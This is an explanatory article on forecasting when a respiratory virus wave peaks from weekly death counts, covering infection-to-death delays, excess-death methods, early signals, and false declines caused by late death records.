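# Forecasting the peak and decline of a respiratory virus wave from weekly death counts

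## Weekly death counts and what a turning point is

In a wave of influenza, COVID-19 or another respiratory virus, weekly deaths rise, peak and fall. Public health agencies count these deaths, mostly from death certificates, and publish the counts weekly. Forecasters use the counts to judge whether the peak has passed and, if it has not, to predict when it will come and how high it will be. The peak is obvious on a chart of a finished wave but much less so during the wave, because the newest counts are incomplete and growth in deaths can slow for weeks before deaths fall.

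### How a wave turns

A wave grows while each infected person infects, on average, more than one other. This average at a given time is the reproduction number. At 1.5, a hundred infected people infect 150, who infect 225. The reproduction number drops as people recover with some immunity, leaving fewer people to infect, and it may also drop because people keep apart or the season changes. New infections fall once it stays below 1. At 0.8, a hundred infected people infect 80, who infect 64. Deaths turn later than infections because most people who die in a given week caught the virus some weeks before.

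Nobody observes the reproduction number directly. Anyone with a weekly death series can, however, work out its growth rate, the proportional change in the count from one week to the next. If 100 people die in one week and 180 in the next, the growth rate is 80 divided by 100, or +80%. Here is a made-up wave:

| Week | Deaths | Change in deaths | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 180 | +80 | +80% |
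| 3 | 290 | +110 | +61% |
| 4 | 410 | +120 | +41% |
| 5 | 510 | +100 | +24% |
| 6 | 570 | +60 | +12% |
| 7 | 590 | +20 | +4% |
| 8 | 560 | −30 | −5% |
| 9 | 480 | −80 | −14% |
| 10 | 390 | −90 | −19% |

The growth rate is already falling in week 3, but deaths keep rising until week 7. The largest weekly increase of the wave, 120 deaths, comes in week 4, even though the growth rate has fallen to half of what it was. Slowing growth does not guarantee a peak. If the rate had settled at +10%, deaths would have doubled about every seven weeks.

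The turning point, or peak week, is the week with the highest true number of deaths, followed by a sustained fall. In the table it is week 7, and the growth rate turns negative just after it. The "true" number is how many people died that week, whatever the database shows at the time. The fall has to be sustained because weekly counts also move by chance. If the underlying death rate had stayed at about 575 a week and deaths were independent of one another, a drop of 30 or more from one week to the next, like the one from week 7 to week 8, would still happen roughly one time in five.

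### Whose deaths the series counts

Several kinds of weekly death series are in use, and they can peak in different weeks. The narrowest counts death certificates coded for COVID-19 or influenza. It is specific to the virus, but it includes a death only if someone recognised the virus, usually through a test. *Estimating the early death toll of COVID-19 in the United States* (Weinberger, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that laboratory testing captured only one in seven US deaths from the 2009 influenza pandemic.

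A broader series counts every death whose certificate mentions pneumonia or influenza. US health officials have used it to gauge the severity of respiratory epidemics since the 1918 pandemic. It includes people who died of viral pneumonia without being tested, but it also includes year-round pneumonia deaths from other causes. It misses deaths that the virus caused without pneumonia. Weinberger and colleagues note that fewer than half of the certificates that named COVID-19 in the early US data also listed pneumonia.

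To separate a wave from this year-round background, epidemiologists estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect for the time of year. The classic method is Robert Serfling's, from 1963. Serfling fitted a curve to past weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza outside epidemics, using a long-term trend plus sine and cosine terms that repeat every year:

expected deaths in week *t* = *a* + *bt* + *c* sin(2π*t*/52) + *d* cos(2π*t*/52)

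Extended into the current season, the curve gives the expected number, and the excess is the observed number minus the expected one.

Weinberger and colleagues applied a later version of this method to the first weeks of COVID-19 in the United States. They fitted the seasonal curve to data from January 2015 to 8 February 2020, adjusted for how much influenza was circulating, and projected it to 28 March. In the states they covered, pneumonia and influenza deaths exceeded the curve by 3,101 (95% interval 2,769 to 3,433), compared with 1,958 officially reported COVID-19 deaths. The gap varied widely between states. California had 399 excess deaths and 101 reported COVID-19 deaths, while Texas had 176 and 27. The figures were close in Washington state, where testing was intense, with 187 excess deaths and 207 reported ones.

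The same study found that pneumonia and influenza deaths in Florida and Georgia began to rise several weeks before testing became widespread. While testing is still spreading, the count of deaths coded to the virus grows partly because doctors recognise more of them, so its growth rate can overstate the growth of the wave. Excess deaths avoid this problem but still depend on how fast death certificates arrive. Michigan had only 37 excess deaths against 92 reported COVID-19 deaths, which the researchers attributed to possible delays in the certificate data.

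Excess deaths can also be counted across all causes, which avoids the question of how each death was coded. *Excess mortality in the United States…* (Rivera, Rosenbaum and Quispe, 2020) estimated between 100,013 and 127,501 excess deaths from 21 March to 9 May 2020, when the official COVID-19 count was 78,834. Some of these people may not have had the virus. Emergency visits for asthma in New York City were 64% below the expected level in those weeks, and some people who stayed away from hospital may have died of other illnesses. A peak in all-cause excess deaths therefore reflects everything unusual that affected deaths at the time, although in a bad spring the virus accounts for most, but perhaps not all, of the excess.

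The last kind of series is the share of all deaths that involve the virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) chose it as the primary indicator of COVID-19 mortality for the period after the federal health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, as the American Hospital Association (2023) reported. Late records distort a share less than a count. If 500 of a week's 10,000 deaths involve COVID-19 and only 60% of all certificates have arrived, the database holds about 300 out of 6,000, which is still 5%. This works only if certificates that name the virus arrive as promptly as the rest. The share also depends on total deaths, so it can start to fall while COVID-19 deaths are still rising. If COVID-19 deaths rise from 500 to 520 in a week when influenza or cold weather pushes total deaths from 10,000 to 11,000, the share drops from 5% to 4.7%.

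### Which week a death belongs to

Suppose a woman dies on Thursday 17 December. The registrar records her death on Monday 21 December, and the health department first includes it in a published total on Tuesday 5 January. US disease reporting uses weeks that run from Sunday to Saturday. On that calendar, her death falls in the week ending 19 December by week of death, 26 December by week of registration, and 9 January by week of report.

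The turning point defined above is based on the week in which deaths occurred. Counts by week of death are always missing some records for the latest weeks. In 2020, the US National Center for Health Statistics, the part of CDC that compiles death certificates, released its weekly figures with a two-week lag, and they were still incomplete. Rivera and colleagues compared successive releases and found that the counts grew each time, most for recent weeks. Such figures are called provisional counts, and a week's completeness is the share of its eventual deaths already in the database. Low completeness in the newest weeks can make deaths appear to have peaked when they are still rising.

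In counts by week of report, the newest week does not fill up later in the same way, but its level depends partly on when offices did their work. A holiday closure produces a dip, then a jump when staff catch up, and a backlog of old deaths can create a peak in a week when few people died. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from independent teams, used data of this sort. Its weekly deaths were the differences between running totals that Johns Hopkins University published each day (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026, *The influence of ensemble size and composition…*), so a country that removes wrongly attributed deaths from its total can have a negative count for a week.

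Forecasters also have to decide when to treat a count as final. The European hub's guide for participating teams, *Targets and horizons*, set the cutoff at four weeks after the week in question and excluded any later revisions.

### Estimating, detecting and forecasting

In the made-up wave, a forecaster checks the database at the end of week 9. It shows 590 deaths for week 7, 500 for week 8 and 310 for week 9, and the last two figures will grow. Nowcasting is estimating what recent weeks' counts will be once all the records have arrived, here about 560 for week 8 and 480 for week 9. Detection is deciding from those estimates that deaths peaked in week 7 and that the fall is not a fluke. Forecasting is predicting when a future peak will come and how high it will be, as a colleague would have had to do in week 4, when deaths were at 410 and climbing.

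An error in one task can affect the others. A nowcast of 600 for week 8 instead of 560 would hide the turn, and a forecast that starts from the wrong level or growth rate carries the error forward. A nowcast can be wrong because the certificates for some deaths have not yet arrived, whereas a forecast can also be wrong because it depends on future infections and behaviour.

A single system may handle more than one of them. The European hub numbered its weeks by forecast horizon, the number of weeks from the forecast date to the predicted week. Horizons of 1 to 4 were for forecasts proper, and zero or negative horizons were for estimates of past weeks whose figures might still change. Teams could predict up to 20 weeks ahead, but the hub warned them to submit only predictions they were happy to have compared with the outcome. CDC runs a detection model on emergency department visits. According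 to agency text reposted in the forum thread *US FluView*, the model helps determine whether new infections in a state are growing or declining but does not estimate how many there are.

### Why deaths, when they come so late

Hospital admissions and emergency visits usually turn before deaths do, so they give an earlier sign of a peak. But death counts depend less on testing than case counts do, because a death produces a certificate whether or not anyone tested the person. Weinberger and colleagues cite an estimate that confirmed cases captured only 10–15% of US infections in February and March 2020. If a country halves its testing, its case count may peak while the epidemic is still growing. Testing affects all-cause death counts least, and has more effect on counts of deaths coded to one virus.

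Deaths also measure harm, which infections alone do not. For the influenza season that began in autumn 2026, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) estimates at least 3.7 million illnesses, 50,000 hospitalisations and 2,800 deaths up to mid-November. That is about one death for every 1,300 illnesses, though the ratio can differ widely by virus and age group. Because deaths are rare, chance alone will move the count by four or five in a state with 20 deaths a week, enough to obscure a 20% rise or fall.

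### What official forecasts cover now

Official forecasters now largely predict targets other than deaths. FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting project, which began in 2013, now predicts hospital admissions and the percentage of emergency department visits due to flu. On 20 November 2026, its forecast for the week ending 5 December, three weeks past the latest data, ranged from 9,200 to 36,100 admissions and from 1.7% to 7.6% of emergency visits. The targets for COVID-19 are the same. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) put admissions at about 3,600 for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% prediction interval from 2,500 to 5,800. CDC still publishes death data for these viruses, but the accompanying forecasts on its page *Severe Viral Respiratory Illness* (2026) are for admissions and emergency visits.

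Death forecasts were a central product during the pandemic. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined many teams' predictions into one ensemble forecast of weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead. It stopped accepting death forecasts in the week of 6 March 2023 and closed to all submissions on 1 May 2024. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) confirms the month in which death forecasts stopped. The hub has since reopened under CDC's coordination, but it does not include death forecasts. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that the agency focuses on hospital admissions because hospitals report them widely, they are usually numerous enough to forecast while deaths are rarer, and hospitals can respond to a predicted surge by adding staff or delaying elective operations.

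The end of death forecasting in Europe is harder to date. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched its COVID-19 hub in March 2021. According to the hub's guide, which has worked examples from March 2023, the hub still invited forecasts of deaths, though hospitalisations had become the priority. The weekly software releases listed by European Modelling Hubs (2024) show that the hub operated until at least May 2024. For the 2024/25 season, ECDC merged it into a wider platform, RespiCast. ECDC's *Respicast 2024/25 forecasting season is starting!* (2024) lists influenza-like illness, acute respiratory infection and COVID-19 hospitalisations as the targets, with a first deadline of 23 October 2024. European death forecasts therefore ended by that month at the latest. Research on the old forecasts continues, and Becker and colleagues, publishing in November 2026, scored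 death forecasts that teams had made between March 2021 and March 2022.

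## The delay from infection to death, and the signals that turn earlier

Weekly deaths turn later than infections and rise and fall more gradually, because some patients die within days of infection and others after more than a month. A forecaster who knows the length and variability of the delay from infection to death can predict deaths from infections or reconstruct infections from deaths. Earlier signals such as hospital admissions can also help predict deaths, as long as their relation to deaths stays steady.

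### Expected deaths as a sum over past infections

The people who die on a given day caught the virus on many different days. To predict how many will die, a forecaster takes each earlier day in turn and multiplies the number of people infected that day by the share of them who will die, and by the share of those deaths that come after exactly that many days. Adding up the results gives:

expected deaths on day *t* = sum over *k* = 0, 1, 2, … of *I*(*t* − *k*) × *p* × *f*(*k*)

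Here *I*(*t* − *k*) is the number of people infected *k* days before day *t*. The fatality risk *p* is the probability that an infected person dies of the infection. The infection-to-death delay *f*(*k*) is the probability that someone who dies does so *k* days after infection, so its values add up to 1. If 10,000 people catch a virus on 1 March and the fatality risk is 0.6%, about 60 of them will die. If *f*(20) is 5%, about three of the 60 will die on 21 March. Some people infected on 2 March will also die on 21 March, after 19 days, and adding up the deaths from every day of infection gives the total for 21 March. This kind of sum is called a convolution.

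The actual number of deaths varies by chance around the expected number. The formula uses the same fatality risk and the same delay for every day of infection, although both can change during a wave.

### How long the delay is

The delay consists of the incubation period, from infection to first symptoms, and the illness, from first symptoms to death. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Simon Wood (2021) used an incubation period with a mean of 5.8 days, from a distribution fitted in a review of earlier studies. For the illness, Wood combined three small studies from early 2020, two of patients in Wuhan and one of patients in several countries. Later estimates rest on more data. *Inference of COVID-19 epidemiological distributions from Brazilian hospital data* gives a shorter mean, while *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions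 against the resurgence of COVID-19*, on Europe's second wave, uses a more spread-out delay that ends when the death is reported. For influenza, *Time variations in the transmissibility of pandemic influenza in Prussia, Germany* gives figures from the 1918–19 pandemic.

| Virus and patients | Mean time from symptoms to death (days) | Standard deviation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Wuhan, 24 patients | 17.8 | 8.4 |
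| COVID-19, Wuhan, 41 patients | 20 | 10 |
| COVID-19, several countries, 34 patients | 20.2 | 11.6 |
| COVID-19, Brazilian hospitals | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| COVID-19, Europe, second wave (to reported death) | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| Influenza, Prussia, 1918–19 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

The influenza delay is about half as long. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza* reports that the most common time from symptoms to death was seven days across age groups, adds 1.5 days for incubation and rounds the total to nine. These figures are old, however, and a patient who would have died within a week in 1918 may now survive longer in intensive care.

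Estimates of the delay made early in an epidemic tend to be too short. When infections are growing fast, most patients fell ill recently, and the recorded deaths include only those of them who died quickly. Statisticians call this right truncation. In the 34-patient study in the table, Linton and colleagues' *Incubation Period and Other Epidemiological Characteristics of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Infections* (2020), correcting for it raised the mean from 14.5 days to 20.2. Records can also be incomplete. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* describes UK data from 9 April 2020 in which only 316 of 7,415 deaths had a known date of first symptoms.

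### A worked example

Adding the mean incubation period of 5.8 days to the mean of 17.8 days from symptom onset to death in the first Wuhan study gives a mean delay from infection to death of 23.6 days. If the two periods are independent, their variances also add, giving a standard deviation of 9 days.

Now take a wave in which daily infections follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 14 days, peaking at 100,000 a day. With a fatality risk of 0.6% and no variation in the delay, deaths would follow the same curve 23.6 days later and peak at 600 a day. Variation spreads them out. If the delay is bell-shaped too, the standard deviation of the death curve is

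√(14² + 9²) = 16.6 days

The total number of deaths is the same, so the wider curve is lower. It peaks at about 505 deaths a day, which is 84% (14/16.6) of what the peak would have been without the spread in delays. The table shows both curves, each as a percentage of its own peak.

| Days after infections peak | Infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | 61% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 7 | 88% | 61% |
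| 14 | 61% | 85% |
| 21 | 32% | 99% |
| 28 | 14% | 97% |
| 42 | 1% | 54% |

When infections peak, about 92% of the wave's deaths are still to come. Daily deaths are at 37% of their eventual peak, and they rise by two-thirds over the following week. By the time deaths peak, infections have fallen to a quarter of their highest level. Real delays have a longer right tail than a bell curve, which moves the peak in deaths a day or so earlier but changes little else.

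Influenza deaths follow infections more closely. With the Prussian delay and 1.5 days of incubation, the mean time from infection to death is 10.5 days. For the same infection curve, deaths are already at 79% of their peak when infections peak.

The delay also limits how far ahead anyone can predict deaths without predicting infections. For COVID-19, if infections are steady, nearly nine in ten of the people who will die two weeks from now are already infected, compared with only about a quarter of those who will die four weeks from now.

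### Working back from deaths to infections

Forecasters often want to work backward from deaths to infections, since a turn in infections means that a turn in deaths will follow. The simplest method is to shift the death curve back by the mean delay. Gostic and colleagues explain in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (2020) that this does not remove the blurring caused by the delay. In the example above, the shifted curve would peak on the right day but still have a standard deviation of 16.6 days instead of 14, so infections would seem to fall more slowly than they did.

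Another shortcut subtracts a random delay, drawn from the distribution, from each date of death. This makes the blurring worse, widening the curve to 18.9 days in the example. Wood points out that the method is wrong because the delay depends on the date of death. Late in a wave, when few people have caught the virus recently, most of those who die were ill for a long time. Drawing their delays from the overall distribution places many of their infections too late, which can hide a fall in infections altogether.

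The sounder approach, deconvolution, looks for an infection curve that reproduces the observed deaths when put through the formula. Goldstein, Dushoff and colleagues (2009), in *Reconstructing influenza incidence by deconvolution of daily mortality time series*, used a method from optics, the Richardson–Lucy algorithm. It starts with a guess at the infection curve and calculates the deaths that would result. Where actual deaths are higher, it scales up the infections that would have contributed to them, and where they are lower, it scales them down, then repeats the process. Goldstein and colleagues applied it to the 1918 influenza epidemic in New York State and Philadelphia, and in Philadelphia they found a drop just before official control measures began. The study of Prussia also worked back from deaths, but only to the onset of symptoms. It dated the peak in onsets to 22 October 1918,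 eight to ten days before deaths peaked.

Different infection curves can produce the same weekly deaths. Suppose half of all deaths come two weeks after infection and half come three weeks after. If the number of fatal infections alternates between 40 and 60 from week to week, there will be 50 deaths every week, just as there would be with 50 fatal infections every week. Estimating infections from real death counts can therefore turn random fluctuations in deaths into large, spurious swings in infections. Statisticians usually prevent this by favoring smooth infection curves, but this can also hide a sudden change that really happened.

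Recent infections are the hardest to estimate from deaths. With the COVID-19 delay above, of the people infected two weeks ago who will die, only about one in nine have died so far. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* describes a version of the algorithm that corrects for infections whose outcome is not yet in the data, but the correction cannot supply the missing information. If the assumed delay is three days too long, the estimated peak in infections will be about three days too early.

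### Did UK infections fall before the first lockdown?

The best-known use of this reverse step is disputed. In March 2020 the UK government introduced restrictions in stages, and the first full lockdown began on 24 March. Wood used death counts to estimate whether infections were still rising by then.

Wood fitted a smooth curve of fatal infections (those that later led to death) to daily UK deaths by date of death up to 27 June 2020. To allow for uncertainty about the delay, Wood repeated the calculation with 100 plausible delay distributions and pooled the results. In the pooled results, fatal infections were in substantial decline before 24 March. Wood had reached the same conclusion at the start of May 2020, using only the first 50 days of reported deaths. Wood estimated that fatal infections in Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, peaked just a day or two after those in the UK. Wood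 also fed the infection curve for English hospital deaths into a simple transmission model and estimated that the reproduction number was below 1 before lockdown and fell further afterwards.

This contradicted Flaxman and colleagues, who had concluded in *Nature* in 2020 that the UK reproduction number dropped below 1 only with full lockdown. Both analyses used deaths and a similar delay, so the disagreement came mainly from Flaxman and colleagues' assumptions about transmission. Their model allowed the reproduction number to change only on the dates of government measures, and assumed that a few large changes were more likely than several small ones. It also assumed that every measure except lockdown had the same effect in each European country. When Wood let the reproduction number vary smoothly in the same model, it too showed infections falling before lockdown.

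The most serious objection to Wood's analysis is that it assumes infections change smoothly. If infections had doubled every three days until lockdown and then dropped overnight, a smooth curve might start falling too soon. Wood tested this with simulated data in which infections dropped to a fifth of their peak at lockdown and then shrank by 5% a day. The method dated the simulated peak two or three days before lockdown instead of one. Wood then relaxed the smoothness requirement around 24 March until the model dated the simulated peak correctly. The relaxed model moved the most likely peak in the real hospital data only one day later, still before lockdown.

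Some patients caught the virus in hospital and, because they were already frail, probably died sooner after infection than others. If their deaths peaked early, the estimated peak of community infections would be too early. Wood did not know how many such deaths there were, but argued that they would have to be a large share to change the conclusion. Care homes often attributed deaths to COVID-19 without a test, which is a reason to prefer the hospital series. Survival in hospital also improved from late March, so fatal infections may have fallen faster than infections as a whole. Wood estimated that this could make the peak of all infections up to a day later.

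The assumed delay is also uncertain. In the three studies Wood used, the average time from symptoms to death was about 19.5 days. If British patients had died as quickly as the Brazilian ones, after an average of 15.2 days, the estimated peak would move about four days later, which could be late enough to reach the start of lockdown. Wood checked the assumption against records of deaths in English hospitals and found them consistent with the published studies, but those records mixed infections caught in the community with those caught in hospitals.

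Together, the checks make an early peak more likely than not, but the method's possible errors add up to several days, which makes a gap of only several days hard to establish. Wood accepts that the analysis is not proof, because nobody was testing random samples of the population early in the epidemic. According to an updated abstract of Wood's preprint (2020), estimates from the main UK infection surveys support the result. An early peak would not mean that lockdown was unnecessary, because the analysis, as Wood says, cannot show what would have happened without it.

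### Predicting deaths from earlier signals

Forecasters rarely know the number of infections during a wave, but other signals are counts of people at some point between infection and death. The same formula works for these signals if the signal replaces infections, the ratio of deaths to the signal replaces the fatality risk, and the time from the signal to death replaces the delay from infection to death.

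*Estimating age-specific COVID-19 fatality risk and time to death* found an average of 18.1 days from diagnosis to death in Australian data, with little difference between age groups. Hospital admissions come later than diagnoses. In Linton and colleagues' early data, patients who died had entered hospital about six days after their first symptoms, which would leave roughly two weeks before death. Calls to nurse advice lines can come before a diagnosis, because people often phone about a fever before they see a doctor. The concentration of virus in wastewater can turn even earlier, and it doesn't depend on testing because infected people shed virus into the sewers whether or not they seek care. The number of infections is hard to estimate from this concentration because it also varies with how much virus each person sheds and with dilution by rain.

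This made-up example projects deaths from hospital admissions. In May 2026, CDC reported estimates of at least 390,000 hospitalisations and 24,000 deaths for the 2025–26 influenza season, or about six deaths per 100 admissions. The example therefore assumes that 6% of patients die, with 30% of those deaths in the week of admission, 50% a week later and 20% two weeks later. Admissions over six weeks are 1,000, 1,500, 1,800, 1,600, 1,200 and 900. The last column shows the result if patients admitted from week 4 onwards are older and 8% of them die.

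| Week | Admissions | Deaths at 6% | Deaths if the ratio rises to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,800 | 89 | 89 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 101 | 110 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 91 | 114 |
| 6 | 900 | 71 | 95 |

With a steady ratio, deaths peak in week 4, a week after admissions. If the ratio rises, deaths are higher and peak in week 5. A forecaster who saw admissions fall in week 4 and kept the old ratio would predict the peak in deaths a week too soon.

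These ratios drift for several reasons. Waves often start among children or young adults and reach older people later, which raises the number of deaths per infection. More testing finds more mild cases and lowers the number of deaths per case, even if the epidemic has not changed. Better treatment lowers the number of deaths per admission. A new variant can be more or less severe, and vaccination can change the ratio quickly. The UK gave its first COVID-19 vaccines to the people most at risk, so from December 2020 fatal infections were no longer a constant share of all infections, as Wood notes.

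The delay can also change. *Machine learning mathematical models for incidence estimation during pandemics* uses a mean time to death of 18.1 days for the second COVID-19 wave, two days shorter than the first-wave estimate, because hospital stays had become shorter. Forecasters can re-estimate the ratio and the delay from recent weeks, but they do not yet know the outcomes of the newest patients.

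### Do early signals improve forecasts?

A signal can turn before deaths do and still add little to a forecast if recent values of the series being forecast already contain most of the same information. Forecasters can test this by making the same forecast with and without the signal, using only data available at the time.

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, did this for COVID-19 cases in 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020. Their basic model predicted the case rate 7 to 21 days ahead from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks before:

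predicted rate = *a* + *b*₀ × (rate now) + *b*₁ × (rate 7 days ago) + *b*₂ × (rate 14 days ago)

They then added the same three terms for one extra signal at a time. Three signals came from medical insurance claims. The other two were a Facebook survey that asked people whether they knew someone ill nearby, and Google searches about loss of smell or taste. The researchers scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, a penalty that grows with the width of a forecast's ranges and with how far the outcome falls outside them.

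Most of the signals helped a little. Even the best models scored only about 20% better than a baseline that carried the latest value forward, and the advantage shrank to about 10% at three weeks. To check that the signals caused the improvement, the researchers replaced them with random noise, and the gain essentially disappeared. The benefit was less clear for whole states, where case counts are less noisy.

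The signals also helped most when forecasters needed them least, while cases were flat or falling. Some made forecasts worse while cases were rising. One reason is that the signals ran ahead of cases less clearly during rises. Google searches were the only signal that improved forecasts on average in those periods, but McDonald and colleagues gave them an advantage by using the final search data with no delay. In 2020, Google published those data at least a week late. For the other signals, the researchers used the versions available on each forecast date. When they reran the experiments with final data throughout, the models appeared up to 10% more accurate than they would have been in real use.

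Later work on hospital admissions was no more encouraging. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (2023) tested whether reported cases improved forecasts of admissions in California and Massachusetts. Cases turned only slightly earlier than admissions, whether counted by test date or report date, and no model that used recent cases was consistently more accurate than forecasting without them.

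Spreco, Eriksson and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Detection and Prediction of Influenza Activity for Real-Time Surveillance*, used calls about fever to a nurse line to predict when influenza diagnoses would peak in a Swedish county of 445,000 people. They fitted a straight line to each seven-day stretch of calls and, once calls had clearly risen, took the first clear fall as the sign that calls had peaked. They then predicted that diagnoses would peak about 14 days after the calls, with small adjustments because clinics were closed at weekends. To predict the height of the peak, they fitted a bell-shaped curve to the diagnoses so far.

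In the 2008–09 season, the predicted peak was seven days too early and 26% too low, at 6.3 daily diagnoses per 100,000 people instead of 8.5. Much of the error in height came from the error in timing, since the method would have predicted 7.7 with the correct date. Either the calls ran about three weeks ahead of the diagnoses that year, or the method dated the peak in calls too early. The study covered only one season, and Spreco and colleagues had also used that season to set the thresholds for detecting its start. They say that this is not enough to judge the method.

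None of these tests included forecasts of deaths. Early signals should help more with deaths, because two or three weeks usually pass between a COVID-19 diagnosis and death, whereas cases and admissions turn at almost the same time. But a projection of deaths also depends on the ratio of deaths to the earlier signal, which the forecasts of cases did not need. The tests give little reason to expect these signals to improve accuracy much while a wave is still growing.

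### Admissions and deaths in the 2025–26 US influenza season

US hospital admissions for influenza peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). CDC also reported that the hospitalisation rate in a separate network, which tracks selected counties, peaked in the same week at 12.8 per 100,000 people.

The early figures put the peak in deaths two weeks later. Influenza accounted for 1.9% of US deaths in the week ending 3 January 2026 and 2.1% in the week ending 10 January, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions dip* (2026). CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *US flu activity declines for 3rd straight week but remains elevated* that the share then fell to 1.8% in the week ending 17 January. By the week ending 31 January, the share had fallen for three weeks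 running, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu activity high but easing*. Admissions had dropped well before the share of deaths did. They were down to about 27,000 in the week the share peaked and nearly 18,000 a week later, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu activity falls for 3rd week*.

Because the data are weekly, peaks recorded two weeks apart could actually be about 8 to 20 days apart. That is broadly in line with the influenza delays above, though perhaps a little long, since patients enter hospital some days after their first symptoms. The gap could be longer because patients survive longer in modern hospitals, or because the wave reached older people later than children.

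The gap would have looked shorter at the time. CIDRAP's *US respiratory virus activity reaches high levels as flu, RSV spread* (2026) reported that admissions rose from 33,301 in the week ending 27 December to 39,945 the week after. On those figures, deaths peaked only one week after admissions. Later records raised the first figure by at least a fifth and moved the admissions peak a week earlier. The death percentages were also preliminary, and an equally large revision to the week before or after 10 January would move their peak.

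A signal can also turn upwards without deaths following, as happened that season. CDC reported that influenza activity rose again in the week ending 24 January, after three weeks of decline, as influenza B spread. In the preliminary figures, the share of deaths kept falling that week and the next. *Influenza Activity in the United States* (Budd, 2026), a CDC epidemiologist's summary of the season, reports that influenza B affected 5- to 17-year-olds most. Over the whole season, people aged 65 and over were more than six times as likely as 5- to 17-year-olds to be admitted to hospital with influenza, according to CDC. A forecaster who applied December's ratio of deaths to infections to the new rise would probably have predicted too many deaths.

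## How late death records create a false decline

Death certificates take days or weeks to reach the US national database, so the newest counts are incomplete and can create a false peak even in a fast-growing wave.

### From a death to the weekly file

A doctor, medical examiner or coroner writes the causes of death on the certificate. The state's vital records office registers it and sends it to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). NCHS translates the written causes into standard codes, such as U07.1 for COVID-19 and J09 to J11 for influenza. At the end of each week, it saves a file of all the records it has received and coded so far. A death is missing from that file if any of these steps is unfinished.

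Death certificates are usually filed quickly. *COVID-19 Death Determination Methods, Minnesota, USA, 2020–2022* found a median of eight days or less between death and filing for most groups, but 22 days for deaths with an autopsy. States then pass the records on at very different speeds, some daily and others weekly or monthly, according to CDC's *Technical Notes*, archived in September 2023. Twenty states reported more than three-quarters of deaths within ten days, while three reported fewer than 1%.

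At NCHS, software codes about 90% of records within seconds, and staff code the rest by hand, typically within a week. Hand coding can take longer when deaths surge, and influenza and pneumonia need it more often than other causes. Before NCHS introduced MedCoder in 2022, software coded less than 75% of records, according to CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death*.

### A false peak in a growing wave

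Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen (2025), in *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death*, measured how complete the weekly files were for deaths in 2023. For each week of death, they divided the number of records in each later file by the final number, then averaged the results over the year. The table shows their averages for deaths involving pneumonia, influenza or COVID-19. The other columns apply these averages to a made-up wave in which deaths grow by 20% a week.

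| Weeks since death | Completeness | True deaths | Deaths in the database | Apparent growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.3% | 1,000 | 963 | |
| 7 | 95.4% | 1,200 | 1,145 | +19% |
| 6 | 94.1% | 1,440 | 1,355 | +18% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 1,728 | 1,576 | +16% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 2,074 | 1,758 | +12% |
| 3 | 72.8% | 2,488 | 1,811 | +3% |
| 2 | 52.7% | 2,986 | 1,574 | −13% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 3,583 | 477 | −70% |

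The database shows a peak three weeks ago, although true deaths never stop growing. Even without the last figure, which most people would distrust, the apparent growth rate falls from +19% to −13%, much as it would around a real peak.

The size of the distortion depends on how completeness changes from one week to the next:

apparent growth factor = true growth factor × (completeness of the newer week ÷ completeness of the older week)

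Between three weeks back and two weeks back, the completeness ratio is 52.7/72.8, or 0.72. The raw count rises only if true deaths grow by more than about 38% in that week (72.8/52.7 = 1.38). At that rate, deaths would double in a little over two weeks. For the raw count to rise again in the newest week, true deaths would have to almost quadruple.

In slower waves, the false peak lies further back. Deaths growing at 10% a week appear to have peaked four weeks ago, and those growing at 5% a week appear to have peaked five weeks ago. If deaths are steady, the raw count falls by 28% from three weeks ago to two weeks ago.

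A false peak moves to a later week with each new file, while a real peak stays in the same week once the records are nearly complete. In the example, the count of 1,574 would have grown to about 2,174 a week later, making the week it covers the new peak.

Death records used to arrive more slowly, which made the false decline worse. For deaths from all causes in 2015, CDC put completeness at 27% after two weeks, 54% after four and 75% after eight. The 2023 figures were 53.6%, 85.3% and 97.3%. If deaths were rising 5% a week, the count for four weeks ago would have been 12% lower than the count for eight weeks ago with the 2015 delays, but 7% higher with the 2023 delays.

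However, reporting has not improved steadily at every lag. CDC estimated that about 65% of deaths in 2021 had been reported after two weeks, a higher share than in 2023. Either the earliest records slowed down again or the weeks are counted differently in the two estimates.

CDC's *Provisional COVID-19 Mortality Surveillance* (2026) charts total weekly deaths with a two-week lag. If death records are still about as complete after two weeks as they were in 2023, the newest point on the chart is missing nearly half of that week's deaths.

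### Date of death or date of report

The false peak appears because the database sorts deaths by the week they occurred, and it disappears if the same records are sorted by the week they arrived. If deaths in the example had been growing at 20% a week all along, about 2,600 records would arrive in the latest week, 20% more than the week before. That count is lower than the 3,583 deaths that occurred that week, because many of the records are for earlier weeks when fewer people died, but it grows at the same rate as deaths.

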